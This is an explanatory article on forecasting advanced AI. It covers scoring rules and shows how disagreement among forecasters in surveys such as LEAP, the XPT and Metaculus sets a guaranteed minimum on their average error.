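# What disagreement among AI forecasters reveals about the minimum error of their predictions

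## How AI forecasts are made, compared and scored

AI forecasters make numerical predictions about artificial intelligence, such as the chance that an event happens by a certain date, the score a system will reach on a test, or the year a capability will first appear. They include academics, AI company employees, economists, amateurs and people with a record of accurate prediction. A forecast can be checked when its question resolves, meaning that someone determines the outcome using criteria written in advance.

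Forecasts on many of the AI questions people care most about can't be scored against outcomes for years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of them have known outcomes, and the next batch resolves in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

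Disagreement is visible on the day the forecasts come in, long before the outcome is known. Sarma and colleagues trace some of it to differing definitions of advanced AI, but find that much remains among people who share definitions, training and data. If one forecaster answers 2030 and another answers 2040 to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, and the distance between their answers sets a minimum for their average error. This minimum is useful only if we know whose error it describes and how far the actual error may exceed it.

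### Three forms of forecast

The simplest forecast is a probability for an event that either happens or does not. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the same institute began in 2025, asked for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by each of several dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) prints the full question. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them when the panel received the question.

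Other questions concern a quantity. LEAP asked panelists to forecast the highest accuracy that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Panelists answered with three quantiles, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Someone who enters 40%, 60% and 80% is giving one chance in four that the best score will be below 40%, even odds that it will be below 60%, and one chance in four that it will be above 80%. The middle number can be used alone as a point forecast, and on some questions LEAP asks for only one number.

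The fullest form of forecast is a probability distribution over the year of an event. Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can forecast, asks for one in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The question opened in August 2020 and had drawn about 1,900 forecasters by December 2026. According to Metaculus' instructions, a forecaster drags a slider to shape a bell curve over the possible dates, and can combine several curves with different weights. The scale for this question ends in December 2199, but forecasters can also assign probability to the event happening later or never.

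A distribution includes the information in the simpler forms. The area under the curve before 2040 is the forecaster's probability that the event happens by 2040, and the median is the date with half of the area on either side. Reconstructing a distribution from three quantiles takes guesswork, because they don't show how the forecaster spreads probability over the earliest and latest dates.

Comparing forecasters assumes that they answered the same question, which depends on precise wording. LEAP's FrontierMath question, for example, names Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, as the source of the result and excludes the hardest tier of problems. If the wording is ambiguous, two forecasters may give different answers because they read the question differently, even if they agree about the future. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school teaching from their analysis because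 respondents had read it in opposing ways. Some questions are also less directly about AI than they seem. LEAP asked what percentage of its own panelists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. A spread of answers to this question shows disagreement about how the panel will vote, and only indirectly about AI.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Five of them recur in work on AI forecasts.

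| Score | What it grades | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | A probability *p*; the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens, 0 if not | (*p* − *o*)² | 60% on an event that happens: 0.16. On one that does not: 0.36 |
| Absolute error | A single number | Distance between forecast and outcome | Forecast 60%, outcome 75%: 15 points |
| Squared error | A single number | The same distance, squared | Forecast 60%, outcome 75%: 225 squared points |
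| Log score | The probability *p* given to what happened | ln *p* | 80% on an event that happens: −0.22. On one that does not: −1.61 |
| CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) | A whole distribution | ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x* | Half the probability on 2030, half on 2034, outcome 2030: 1 year |

Lower is better for all of these except the log score, where higher is better and, for probabilities, zero is perfect.

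The CRPS adds up the Brier scores, over all dates *x*, of the question "will the event have happened by *x*?" Each Brier score is the squared gap between *F*(*x*), the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by that date, and *H*(*x*), which is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from the event onwards. In the table's example, the forecaster makes no error about dates before 2030 or after 2034. For the four years between, the forecaster said 50% when the right answer was 100%, which adds 0.25 to the score for each year, or 1 year in total. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one date, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can compare vague forecasts with precise ones in the same unit.

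For a date question, the log score is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome. It ignores distance, so a curve that peaks a year from the outcome gets no credit for being close unless it is also high at the outcome itself. The log score also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%, which raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% and by adding a thin uniform layer to every curve.

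LEAP scores quantiles with a separate rule, called pinball loss. If the outcome is above a forecaster's 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.25 times the distance between them; if it is below, the penalty is 0.75 times the distance. For example, if the 25th percentile is 40%, the penalty is 5 points for an outcome of 60% and 15 points for an outcome of 20%. For the median, both weights are 0.5, so the penalty is half the absolute error.

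These rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that simply pays out the probability placed on the actual outcome. Someone who forecasts whether a fair die will show a six, and who knows that the chance is one in six, would expect 0.72 from an honest answer and 0.80 from answering 5%. Under the Brier score the exaggeration does not pay. If the forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

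(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. The second term does not depend on the report. For the die it is about 0.14, and even a forecaster who knows the exact chance has an average penalty of that size.

Properness matters for the study of disagreement because the distance between two forecasts reflects a difference in beliefs only if people report what they believe. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to submit more extreme forecasts than they believe, since an extreme forecast is more likely to finish first as well as last. A floor computed from these forecasts would still be a true floor on their error, but it would overstate how far apart the forecasters' opinions are.

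### Calibration, consensus and the linear pool

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For quantile forecasts, calibration means, for example, that a quarter of outcomes fall below the 25th percentile. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that events given a 70% chance by the platform's combined forecast happen roughly 70% of the time. Nobody can establish calibration from one question, and a good record on questions that resolved within a year or two is weak evidence of calibration on AI questions that won't resolve for decades.

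Good calibration also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. If three of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who gave 100% to the three that happened and 0% to the rest has a perfect score of 0.

Researchers usually summarise a group's forecasts by their mean or median. Either can be called the consensus, and on AI questions the choice can matter a great deal. If three forecasters answer 2028, 2030 and 2050, their median is 2030 and their mean is 2036. If the last forecaster's answer changes to 2080, the mean rises to 2046 but the median stays at 2030. LEAP mostly reports medians, and Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The mean goes naturally with squared error and the median with absolute error, because each minimises that kind of error over a set of numbers.

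The spread of the forecasts is usually measured by their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Forecasts of 2028, 2030 and 2050 lie 8, 6 and 14 years from their mean of 2036, so their variance is about 99 squared years and their standard deviation is just under 10 years.

When forecasters supply whole probability distributions, an analyst can average them into a linear pool. If one forecaster gives a 20% chance that an event happens by 2030 and another gives 60%, the pool gives 40%, and the same is done for every other date. The pool can show a split between forecasters that averaging their point forecasts would hide. Suppose one forecaster is nearly certain of a year around 2030 and another of a year around 2050. Their mean forecast is 2040, which neither believes, while the pool has peaks near 2030 and 2050 and almost no probability between them.

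LEAP's "pooled distribution" is a linear pool. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three quantiles, then average the curves. They warn that the results are less reliable in the tails, where respondents gave no numbers. They also point out that a pool of calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated. It is usually too wide, because it includes both each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters.

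### Who makes the forecasts

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. A post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants forecast near-term AI benchmark scores, the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the chance of human extinction by 2100, among other things.

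*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the format, in which participants first forecast alone, then joined groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later argued in mixed groups before forecasting again. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the discussion lasted four months. The organisers offered accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they also tested bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for predicting other participants' forecasts, because accuracy prizes for questions about 2100 would take too long to award.

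LEAP is broader and has no debate stage. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of its first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Each survey has five or six questions on subjects such as investment, benchmark scores and employment. Experts who answer for a full year receive $2,000 and superforecasters who do so receive $1,000. Members of the public receive $8 per survey. LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. It grades probabilities with the Brier score, quantiles with pinball loss and single numbers with squared error. If no outside data can settle a question, LEAP will use the panel's own estimates on the resolution date.

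People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to direct resources towards improving the world, made up 28% of LEAP's respondents but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found no meaningful change in the overall results.

Anyone can register on Metaculus, give a probability or a distribution, and revise it until the question closes. Forecasters stake no money, but they compete for places on leaderboards, for medals and, in tournaments, for cash. The platform bases its scores on the log score and averages them over the time a forecast stands. In tournaments, it compares each forecaster's score with the others' scores, adds up the differences, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total. Metaculus calls this scheme "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

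These designs affect how much forecasts differ. Metaculus forecasters can usually see the consensus, and copying it pulls forecasts together without making the consensus more accurate. The platform acknowledges that copying could earn decent scores, so it hides the consensus when a question opens. XPT's participants had months to influence one another, while LEAP's fill in their surveys separately. For date questions, the range Metaculus shows beside the central date gives the quartiles of the community's combined distribution, so it doesn't measure how far apart the individual forecasters are.

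### Minimum, estimate and maximum

One could hope to use the spread of forecasts to find a minimum for the forecasters' error, an estimate of it, or a maximum.

If one forecaster predicts 2030 and another predicts 2040, their absolute errors add up to at least ten years whatever happens, so the average error is at least five years. This is true however skilled or honest the forecasters are. The minimum applies to their average error, so one of them may still be exactly right.

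Estimating the typical error of forecasts from their spread requires an assumption about the errors. If they are independent and have no common lean, the spread shows their typical size. But AI forecasters read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so they may all lean the same way. A shared error moves every forecast by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The spread therefore cannot show whether the assumption holds, and support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the record on resolved questions.

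The spread of forecasts alone does not set a maximum for their error. If every forecaster on a panel answers 2030 and the event happens in 2060, the spread is zero but every forecast is wrong by thirty years. Probability forecasts do have a maximum error, because a Brier score cannot exceed 1, but agreement does not lower that maximum. If all the forecasters give 0% to an event that then happens, they all score 1.

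## The minimum error that a spread guarantees

### Point forecasts

Call two forecasts of the same quantity *a* and *b*, the distance between them *d*, and the outcome *y*. A trip from *a* to *b* by way of *y* can't be shorter than the direct trip, so

|*a* − *y*| + |*b* − *y*| ≥ *d*,

and the average of the two absolute errors is at least *d*/2. It is exactly *d*/2 for every outcome between the forecasts and larger for outcomes outside them. For forecasts of 2030 and 2040, the average error stays at the five-year minimum whether the event happens in 2030, 2033 or 2040, but rises to fifteen years if it happens in 2050. At least one of the two forecasters must miss by *d*/2 or more, though nobody can tell which from the forecasts alone.

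Squared error also has a minimum, but fewer outcomes attain it. If *M* is the midpoint, the forecasts are *M* − *d*/2 and *M* + *d*/2, and multiplying out the squares gives an average squared error of

(*M* − *y*)² + *d*²/4.

If two forecasts are *d* years apart, their average squared error is at least *d*²/4. For forecasts of 2030 and 2040, that minimum is 25 squared years, reached only if the event happens in 2035. If it happens in 2030, one forecast is exactly right and the other is off by ten years, so the average is 50. A single ten-year miss adds more squared error than two five-year misses, though the total absolute error is the same.

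The method extends to any number of forecasters. Write *fᵢ* for the forecast of person *i* and *M* for the mean of all the forecasts. Each person's error splits into two pieces:

*fᵢ* − *y* = (*fᵢ* − *M*) + (*M* − *y*).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (*fᵢ* − *M*)² + (*M* − *y*)² + 2(*fᵢ* − *M*)(*M* − *y*). Now average over the forecasters. The product at the end disappears, because distances from the mean add up to zero when those below it count as negative. What remains is

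average of (*fᵢ* − *y*)² = (*M* − *y*)² + average of (*fᵢ* − *M*)².

The average squared error of the forecasts equals the squared error of the mean forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. The squared error of the mean forecast is unknown until the question resolves, but it can't be negative, so the average squared error is at least as large as the variance. The variance can be calculated as soon as the forecasts are in.

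The minimum average squared error for the earlier forecasts of 2028, 2030 and 2050 is therefore their variance, about 99 squared years. They reach this minimum if the event happens in 2036, their mean. If it happens in 2030, the errors are 2, 0 and 20 years, and the average squared error is about 135, which is the variance plus the square of the mean's six-year error. The minimum average absolute error is the average distance from the median, which is just over seven years here. The forecasts reach that minimum if the event happens in 2030.

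The forecasters can have different weights. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a line-by-line proof for any weights that add up to one. The mean, the variance and the average error must all use the same weights, so a weighted variance sets a minimum for the average error weighted in the same way.

### An identity with several names

The algebra is elementary, and different fields use it differently. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2025) traces its use for combined economic forecasts back at least to a 1983 paper by Engle. In machine learning, the usual reference is *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994). Krogh and Vedelsby studied ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that learn the same task and whose outputs are averaged.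 They called the variance of the outputs the "ambiguity" and stressed that computing it doesn't require knowing any right answers.

Krogh and Vedelsby also stated the identity as a lower bound. When the networks disagree widely on an input, their average error on it must be large, but "a low ambiguity does not necessarily imply a low error". They used the bound to choose training examples for five networks learning a square wave, starting from a single example. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and supplied the right answer for the one on which the networks disagreed most. Networks trained this way ended with significantly lower errors than networks given random examples, and their results varied less from run to run.

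*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to AI models that forecast yes-or-no questions. It ranks each model by how much worse the best available team becomes without it, and connects this ranking to the model's share of the team's variance.

The same equation reached managers and social scientists as the "diversity prediction theorem", which Scott Page, a professor at the University of Michigan, wrote as "crowd error = average error − diversity". Page's lecture slides illustrate it with guesses of a steer's weight that Francis Galton collected. The crowd's squared error was 0.6, the average squared error was 2,956.0, and the diversity, which is the variance of the guesses, was 2,955.4. The mean guess was therefore less than a pound out, and a typical guess was about 54 pounds out. The variance made up almost all of the average squared error only because the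 mean was so close. If everyone had guessed 100 pounds more, the variance would have been the same, but the average squared error would have been about 13,000.

Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, concludes that diversity matters just as much as accurate models for collective predictions. Romaniega (2023) objects that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. Suppose two people forecast 2029 and 2031 for an event that happens in 2030. Their mean is exactly right and their variance is 1. A third person then joins and forecasts 2090. The variance rises to about 801, but the mean moves to 2050 and its squared error rises from 0 to 400, because the third forecast raised the average squared error of the individual forecasts by more than it raised the variance. A low average error guarantees a low error for the mean, but a high variance guarantees only that the average error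 is high.

### Quartiles of a panel

Survey reports often give quartiles but not the variance. Quartiles support a different guarantee, about how many people must miss and by how much. Suppose a quarter of a panel answers *a* or less and another quarter answers *b* or more. If the outcome is at or above the midpoint of *a* and *b*, everyone in the low quarter misses by at least (*b* − *a*)/2. If it is below the midpoint, everyone in the high quarter does. So at least a quarter of the panel must miss by (*b* − *a*)/2 or more.

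LEAP asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2030, counting only vehicles that can drive themselves without human intervention, even if only in limited conditions. Murphy and colleagues estimated the share at 0.27% in late 2024. The experts' median answer was 20%, but a quarter of them said 10% or less and a quarter said 40% or more. Whatever the share is in 2030, at least a quarter of these experts will have missed by at least 15 percentage points. This minimum applies if the share is 25%, midway between 10% and 40%, and it rises as the share moves away from 25% in either direction. If the share is 5%, the quarter who said 40% or more will each have missed by at least 35 points.

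The same calculation works for any LEAP question with published quartiles:

| Quantity | Group | Quartiles of the answers | At least a quarter miss by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous share of ride-hailing trips, 2027 | Experts | 3% and 15% | 6 points |
| The same, 2030 | Experts | 10% and 40% | 15 points |
| The same, 2030 | Superforecasters | 3% and 25% | 11 points |
| The same, 2030 | Public | 5% and 29% | 12 points |
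| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | Experts | 9% and 30% | 10.5 points |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales, 2040 | Experts | 10% and 50% | 20 points |

The superforecasters' minimum error for 2030 is smaller than the experts' because their forecasts are closer together. They aren't necessarily more accurate, since their forecasts may all be wrong. The argument also works across groups. A quarter of the experts said 40% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters said 3% or less, so a quarter of one group or the other must miss by at least 18.5 points.

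Quartiles also set a minimum for the average error. If we pair each expert in the bottom quarter with one in the top quarter, the two forecasts in each pair are at least 30 points apart, so their errors add up to at least 30 points. These pairs make up half the panel, so the panel's average error is at least 7.5 points even if everyone else is exactly right. The full list of answers would give a higher minimum, since the experts in the middle can't all be right either.

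The quartiles must come from the experts' central answers. Murphy and colleagues also report quartiles of 6.9% and 46.2% for the pooled distribution on this question. Half the distance between them is nearly 20 percentage points, but this doesn't guarantee an error of that size, because the pooled distribution includes each expert's own uncertainty. If every expert submitted the same wide distribution, the pooled distribution would be wide even though the experts agreed.

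### Yes-or-no questions

The variance identity also holds for probabilities, with the outcome coded 0 or 1 and the Brier score as the squared error. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 10%, 30% and 80%. The mean forecast is 40% and the variance is 0.087. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, with an average of 0.247. If it happens, the scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, with an average of 0.447.

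The variance is therefore a valid lower bound, but not the highest one. An average Brier score of 0.087 would require an outcome of 0.4, and the outcome can only be 0 or 1. The guaranteed minimum is 0.247, the lower of the two possible averages. Disagreement contributes 0.087 of it. The other 0.16 is the Brier score of a 40% forecast when the event does not happen, and it would remain if all three forecasters had agreed on 40%. In general, the minimum is the variance plus the smaller of *M*² and (1 − *M*)², where *M* is the mean probability.

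A forecaster who knows that the event has a 40% chance still gets a Brier score of 0.16 or 0.36, so the 0.16 shouldn't be counted as a mistake. If the event has some definite chance *q*, then by the same algebra the forecasters' average squared distance from *q* is (*M* − *q*)² plus the variance. Unlike the outcome, *q* could be 40%, which would make the first term zero, so the minimum is exactly the variance. These three people's average squared error in judging the chance itself is therefore at least 0.087.

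The part of the minimum error that comes from disagreement depends on the score, and under absolute error it would be zero. If the event doesn't happen, the three forecasters miss by 10, 30 and 80 points, an average of 40, the same as if all three had said 40%. On a yes-or-no question every forecast lies on the same side of the outcome, so spreading forecasts around the same average increases some misses by exactly as much as it reduces others. Under squared error the spread does raise the average, because the 80% forecast adds more error, compared with a forecast of 40%, than the 10% and 30% forecasts remove.

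### The log score

For the log score, the geometric mean replaces the ordinary mean. It is simplest to use the log loss, −ln *p*, which reverses the score's sign so that lower is better. Here *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened.

For each possible outcome *k*, let *g*(*k*) be the geometric mean of the *n* forecasters' probabilities, the *n*th root of their product. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the average log loss if *k* happens is −ln *g*(*k*). A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means of the forecasters' probabilities add up to 1 over all outcomes. The geometric means therefore add up to a total *Z* that is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if everyone agrees. Dividing by *Z* turns them into a set of probabilities, *G*(*k*) = *g*(*k*)/*Z*, known as the logarithmic pool. Substituting gives

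average log loss = −ln *G*(*k*) − ln *Z*.

Since *G*(*k*) is a probability, −ln *G*(*k*) can't be negative. The average log loss is therefore at least −ln *Z*, whichever outcome occurs.

For forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80%, the geometric means are 0.288 for the event and 0.501 against it, so *Z* is 0.790 and −ln *Z* is 0.24. As with the Brier score, the true minimum is higher, because the pooled forecast also has some loss. The average loss is 0.69 if the event doesn't happen and 1.24 if it does, so it is at least 0.69. Disagreement contributes 0.24 of that minimum, and the remaining 0.45 is the loss if all the forecasters had agreed on the logarithmic pool's 36.5% and the event didn't happen.

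Wood and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, show that for a broad family of scores, the members' average loss equals the loss of a central forecast plus the members' spread around it. The central forecast is the one with the lowest average divergence from the members, and it is the ordinary mean only for some scores. The identity fails if the ordinary mean is used with the log score. The mean of 40% has a lower loss than the members' average by 0.33 if the event happens and by 0.18 if it doesn't, so no single number measures the disagreement before the outcome is known.

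For dates and quantities, the guarantee holds if forecasters assign probabilities to separate years or ranges. With smooth probability curves, −ln *Z* gives only the pool's advantage over the average member, because a curve's height can exceed 1, and then −ln *G* can be negative.

The choice between the two scores matters most for unlikely events. A disagreement between 40% and 60% and one between 0.1% and 20% are almost equal in Brier terms, with variances of 0.0100 and 0.0099. In log terms, −ln *Z* is 0.020 for the first pair and 0.096 for the second, nearly five times as much. A forecaster who says 0.1% is offering odds of 999 to 1 against the event, while one who says 20% is offering 4 to 1. The Brier score depends on the 20 points between them and barely reflects this difference in odds. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.64, but their log losses are 6.9 and 1.6.

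Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, measures disagreement by how far apart the forecasters' scores would be under each possible outcome. It uses Metaculus' version of the log score, in which doubling the probability given to the outcome that occurs adds 100 points. If two forecasters gave an event probabilities of 0.1% and 20%, their scores would differ by 764 points if it happened and 32 if it didn't. Mantic calculates the variance of the scores under each outcome, then averages it over the outcomes. This average shows how much the forecasters' scores could differ on the question, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum, because the scores may differ little under a likely outcome and greatly under an unlikely one, or the reverse.

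### Whole distributions

The CRPS version needs no new algebra, because the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over all dates *x*. At each date the forecasters' cumulative probabilities *Fᵢ*(*x*) have a mean, which is the linear pool's probability, and a variance. Applying the variance identity at every date and adding up gives

average CRPS = CRPS of the linear pool + ∫ variance of *Fᵢ*(*x*) d*x*.

If one forecaster is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2040, their cumulative probabilities differ only between those years, when one is 100% and the other 0%. The variance is 0.25 throughout those ten years, so its integral is 2.5 years. The guaranteed minimum for their average CRPS is five years, as the two-forecaster bound requires, because the CRPS of a certain forecast equals its absolute error. The other 2.5 years are the CRPS of the linear pool, which puts half its probability on each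 date and scores 2.5 for any outcome from 2030 to 2040.

The integral also measures disagreement that is not visible in point forecasts. If one person is certain of 2040 and another spreads probability evenly from 2030 to 2050, both have a median of 2040, so the variance of their medians is zero. But the integrated variance is 0.42 years, or about five months.

Krüger shows that squared error, the Brier score and the CRPS all belong to one family, the kernel scores. A kernel score starts from a measure *L* of the distance between two possible outcomes, subject to a technical condition that makes the score proper. To score a forecast *F* against an outcome *y*, draw *X* and *X*′ independently from *F* and compute

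expected *L*(*X*, *y*) − ½ × expected *L*(*X*, *X*′).

This score is the squared error of the forecast's mean when using squared distance, and the CRPS when using absolute distance. It is the Brier score when the distance is 0 between identical outcomes and 1 between different ones.

Krüger defines disagreement, *D*, as half the expected distance between two draws from the linear pool, minus the average of the same quantity for each forecaster alone. It measures the distance that arises only because the two draws may come from different forecasters. For the forecasters who are certain of 2030 and 2040, two draws from the pool are ten years apart half of the time, so half the expected distance is 2.5 years. Two draws from the same forecaster are always identical, so nothing is subtracted and *D* is 2.5 years, as before. Krüger proves that for every kernel score and every outcome, the pool's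 score equals the forecasters' average score minus *D*. Because kernel scores are never negative, *D* is always a lower bound on the average score. The log score is not a kernel score, because its measure of the distance between two forecasts changes when the forecasts swap places.

Krüger checked the result on US consumers' inflation expectations. Between 2013 and early 2024, 21,469 people assigned probabilities to ten ranges of inflation a year ahead, and Krüger scored their forecasts with a version of the CRPS for ordered categories. As the algebra requires, the pool always scored better than the average respondent by exactly *D*. Disagreement made up 41% of the error that the pool's own distribution implied. It widens a linear pool, which makes the pool look less accurate in advance, and it increases the pool's advantage over its members afterwards.

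### Whose error has a minimum

All these results bound the error of the average member. If you pick a panelist at random and adopt that panelist's forecast, your expected squared error is at least the variance of the panel's forecasts, whatever the outcome.

Disagreement doesn't guarantee a minimum error for the consensus. The squared error of the mean is the only term in the identity that the forecasts don't determine, and it can be zero however widely the panel disagrees. The earlier qualification about yes-or-no questions applies here too, since a mean of 40% can't match an outcome of 0 or 1.

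The spread also doesn't guarantee a minimum error for any particular forecaster. In the ride-hailing example, either an expert who said 10% or one who said 40% may turn out to be exactly right. Each can accept that at least a quarter of the panel will miss by 15 points and, without contradiction, expect not to be in that group. If one panelist is exactly right, the others must account for all of the guaranteed error.

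In a second test, Krüger pooled a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model to predict two measures of US inflation at once, for 119 quarters from late 1994. For the current quarter, the survey scored 1.02 and the model 1.36, where lower is better. Those two scores averaged 1.19, and the pool scored 1.11. The pool beat the average, as it had to, but lost to the survey. For forecasts a year ahead, the pool again beat the average and lost to the better method, which this time was the model.

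Disagreement about the current quarter was usually a small part of the pool's implied error, averaging 6.5%, but it reached 47% at the end of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020. The guaranteed error was largest in those two quarters, and it was mostly the model's. Survey participants, who had more recent information, predicted lower inflation than the model both times, and the outcomes were in line with their predictions.

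### Whether to adopt the average

The identity implies that whenever forecasters disagree, the mean has a lower squared error than the average member. *The Error of Crowds* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues against treating this as a reason for everyone to give up their own view and adopt the mean. The post criticizes "philosophical majoritarianism", the position that one should generally defer to average opinion, and the use of Page's theorem to support it.

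Yudkowsky points out that the identity is a tautology about numbers. If one weighed a group of experts and treated their weights as estimates of the price of oil in 2020, the squared error of the mean weight would still be lower than the average squared error of the individual weights. The identity therefore can't show that opinions contain information or that people ought to defer to one another.

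The recommendation also depends on squaring the errors. In the post's example, a professor tells the class that everyone's answer to a problem missed in the same direction, without saying which, and that each student will lose marks equal to the square root of their error. Two students who missed by 1 and 9 lose 1 and 3 marks, an average of 2. If both switch to the mean of their answers, each misses by 5 and loses 2.24 marks. Under squared error, the same switch would have cut the average penalty from 41 to 25. With square roots, a student who thought of discussion as averaging should refuse to listen to anyone. Yudkowsky regards that as absurd, since talking the problem over would plainly help, and concludes that the value of sharing thoughts has nothing to do with the identity.

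The example counts against the advice to average, but the guaranteed minimum still holds. Under a square-root penalty, the average penalty for two answers a distance *d* apart is at least √*d*/2. The students' answers are 8 apart, so the minimum here is 1.41 marks, which occurs when one of the students is exactly right. Disagreement guarantees error under either penalty, but whether moving to the middle reduces that error depends on the penalty.

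Robin Hanson, an economist, replied in the comments that majoritarianism means averaging people's latest probability distributions and then choosing the best answer for the penalty at hand, not averaging point estimates regardless of the penalty. The class had averaged estimates made before the professor's hint and applied them to a new penalty. Hanson added that an average of estimates depends on an arbitrary choice of variable. If one person expects a type of event once every 5 years and another expects it once every 20, the mean interval is 12.5 years. Expressed as rates, their forecasts are 0.2 and 0.05 a year, with a mean of 0.125, or one event every 8 years. Probabilities don't have this problem, because "more than ten years" and "less than 0.1 a year" describe the same event. The variance does depend on the choice of variable, so a minimum error computed in years can't simply be converted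 into one for rates.

Yudkowsky accepted this as a defence of majoritarianism but not of the argument from the identity, which still needed squared error to be the right penalty. Yudkowsky wrote that the natural penalty for probabilities was the log score, and that the decomposition doesn't apply to it. This part of the reply is too strong, because the version of the decomposition with the geometric mean does apply to the log score, though the ordinary version doesn't.

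Hal Finney defended averaging guesses when accuracy is measured by absolute error. If some people guess too high and others too low, the mean's error is smaller than the average individual error, and if everyone errs in the same direction it is no larger. Finney mentioned a class of 73 students who guessed the number of beans in a jar, where only two guesses were closer than the mean. Yudkowsky replied that such cases are surprising because the errors so nearly cancel, which is a fact about the guessers that no inequality explains.

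Other commenters doubted that people should think of themselves as random members of the group. One had scored 85 on a chemistry exam with a class average of about 42 and saw no reason to copy the class, but would happily defer to others about sports results. Yudkowsky had also concluded, in the exchange with Hanson, that the question is whether people can legitimately believe themselves above average.

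The identity implies that the squared error of the mean is lower than the average member's by the variance, so a forecaster who keeps a separate view in the hope of beating the mean has to expect to beat the average member by more than that. For the forecasters who said 10%, 30% and 80%, that means a Brier score at least 0.087 below the average. If they believe their own numbers, all three will expect to do this, because under a proper score everyone expects to do best with their own forecast. But only the forecasters at 10% and 30% will beat the mean if the event doesn't happen, and only the one at 80% will if it does. Whether any of them is justified in expecting to beat the mean depends on what they know that the others don't.

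## Disagreement between forecasters who know different things

Two people may give an event different probabilities because each has evidence that the other lacks. Both may have reasoned correctly from what they know, yet the difference between their forecasts still guarantees a minimum error. Whether either of them is at fault for that error depends on what "error" means for a probability.

### The error of a probability

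Even someone who knows an event's exact chance can't expect a perfect Brier score. For a fair coin toss, the best possible forecast, 50%, has a realised score (its score against the outcome) of 0.25. A forecast of 70% for heads has an average realised score of 0.29. The extra 0.04 is the 70% forecast's shortfall from the best available probability.

The best available probability depends on whose information it is based on. Suppose the coin has landed and Alice has seen it, but Bob hasn't. Bob's 50% is the best probability given what he knows, so measured against that probability he has no shortfall. Given what Alice knows, the best probability is 0% or 100%, and Bob's shortfall is 0.25.

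Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, compare each forecast with the probability that the forecasters would reach if they shared everything they knew. If a forecaster uses only some of that pooled information, then

expected score = expected score of the pooled-information probability + expected squared distance from it.

This result is called the Pythagorean theorem because its terms add up like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle. Once a question resolves, we can calculate a forecaster's score, but not how much of that error was avoidable. Someone who gave 5% to an event that happened gets a Brier score of about 0.90, even though 5% may have been the best probability available.

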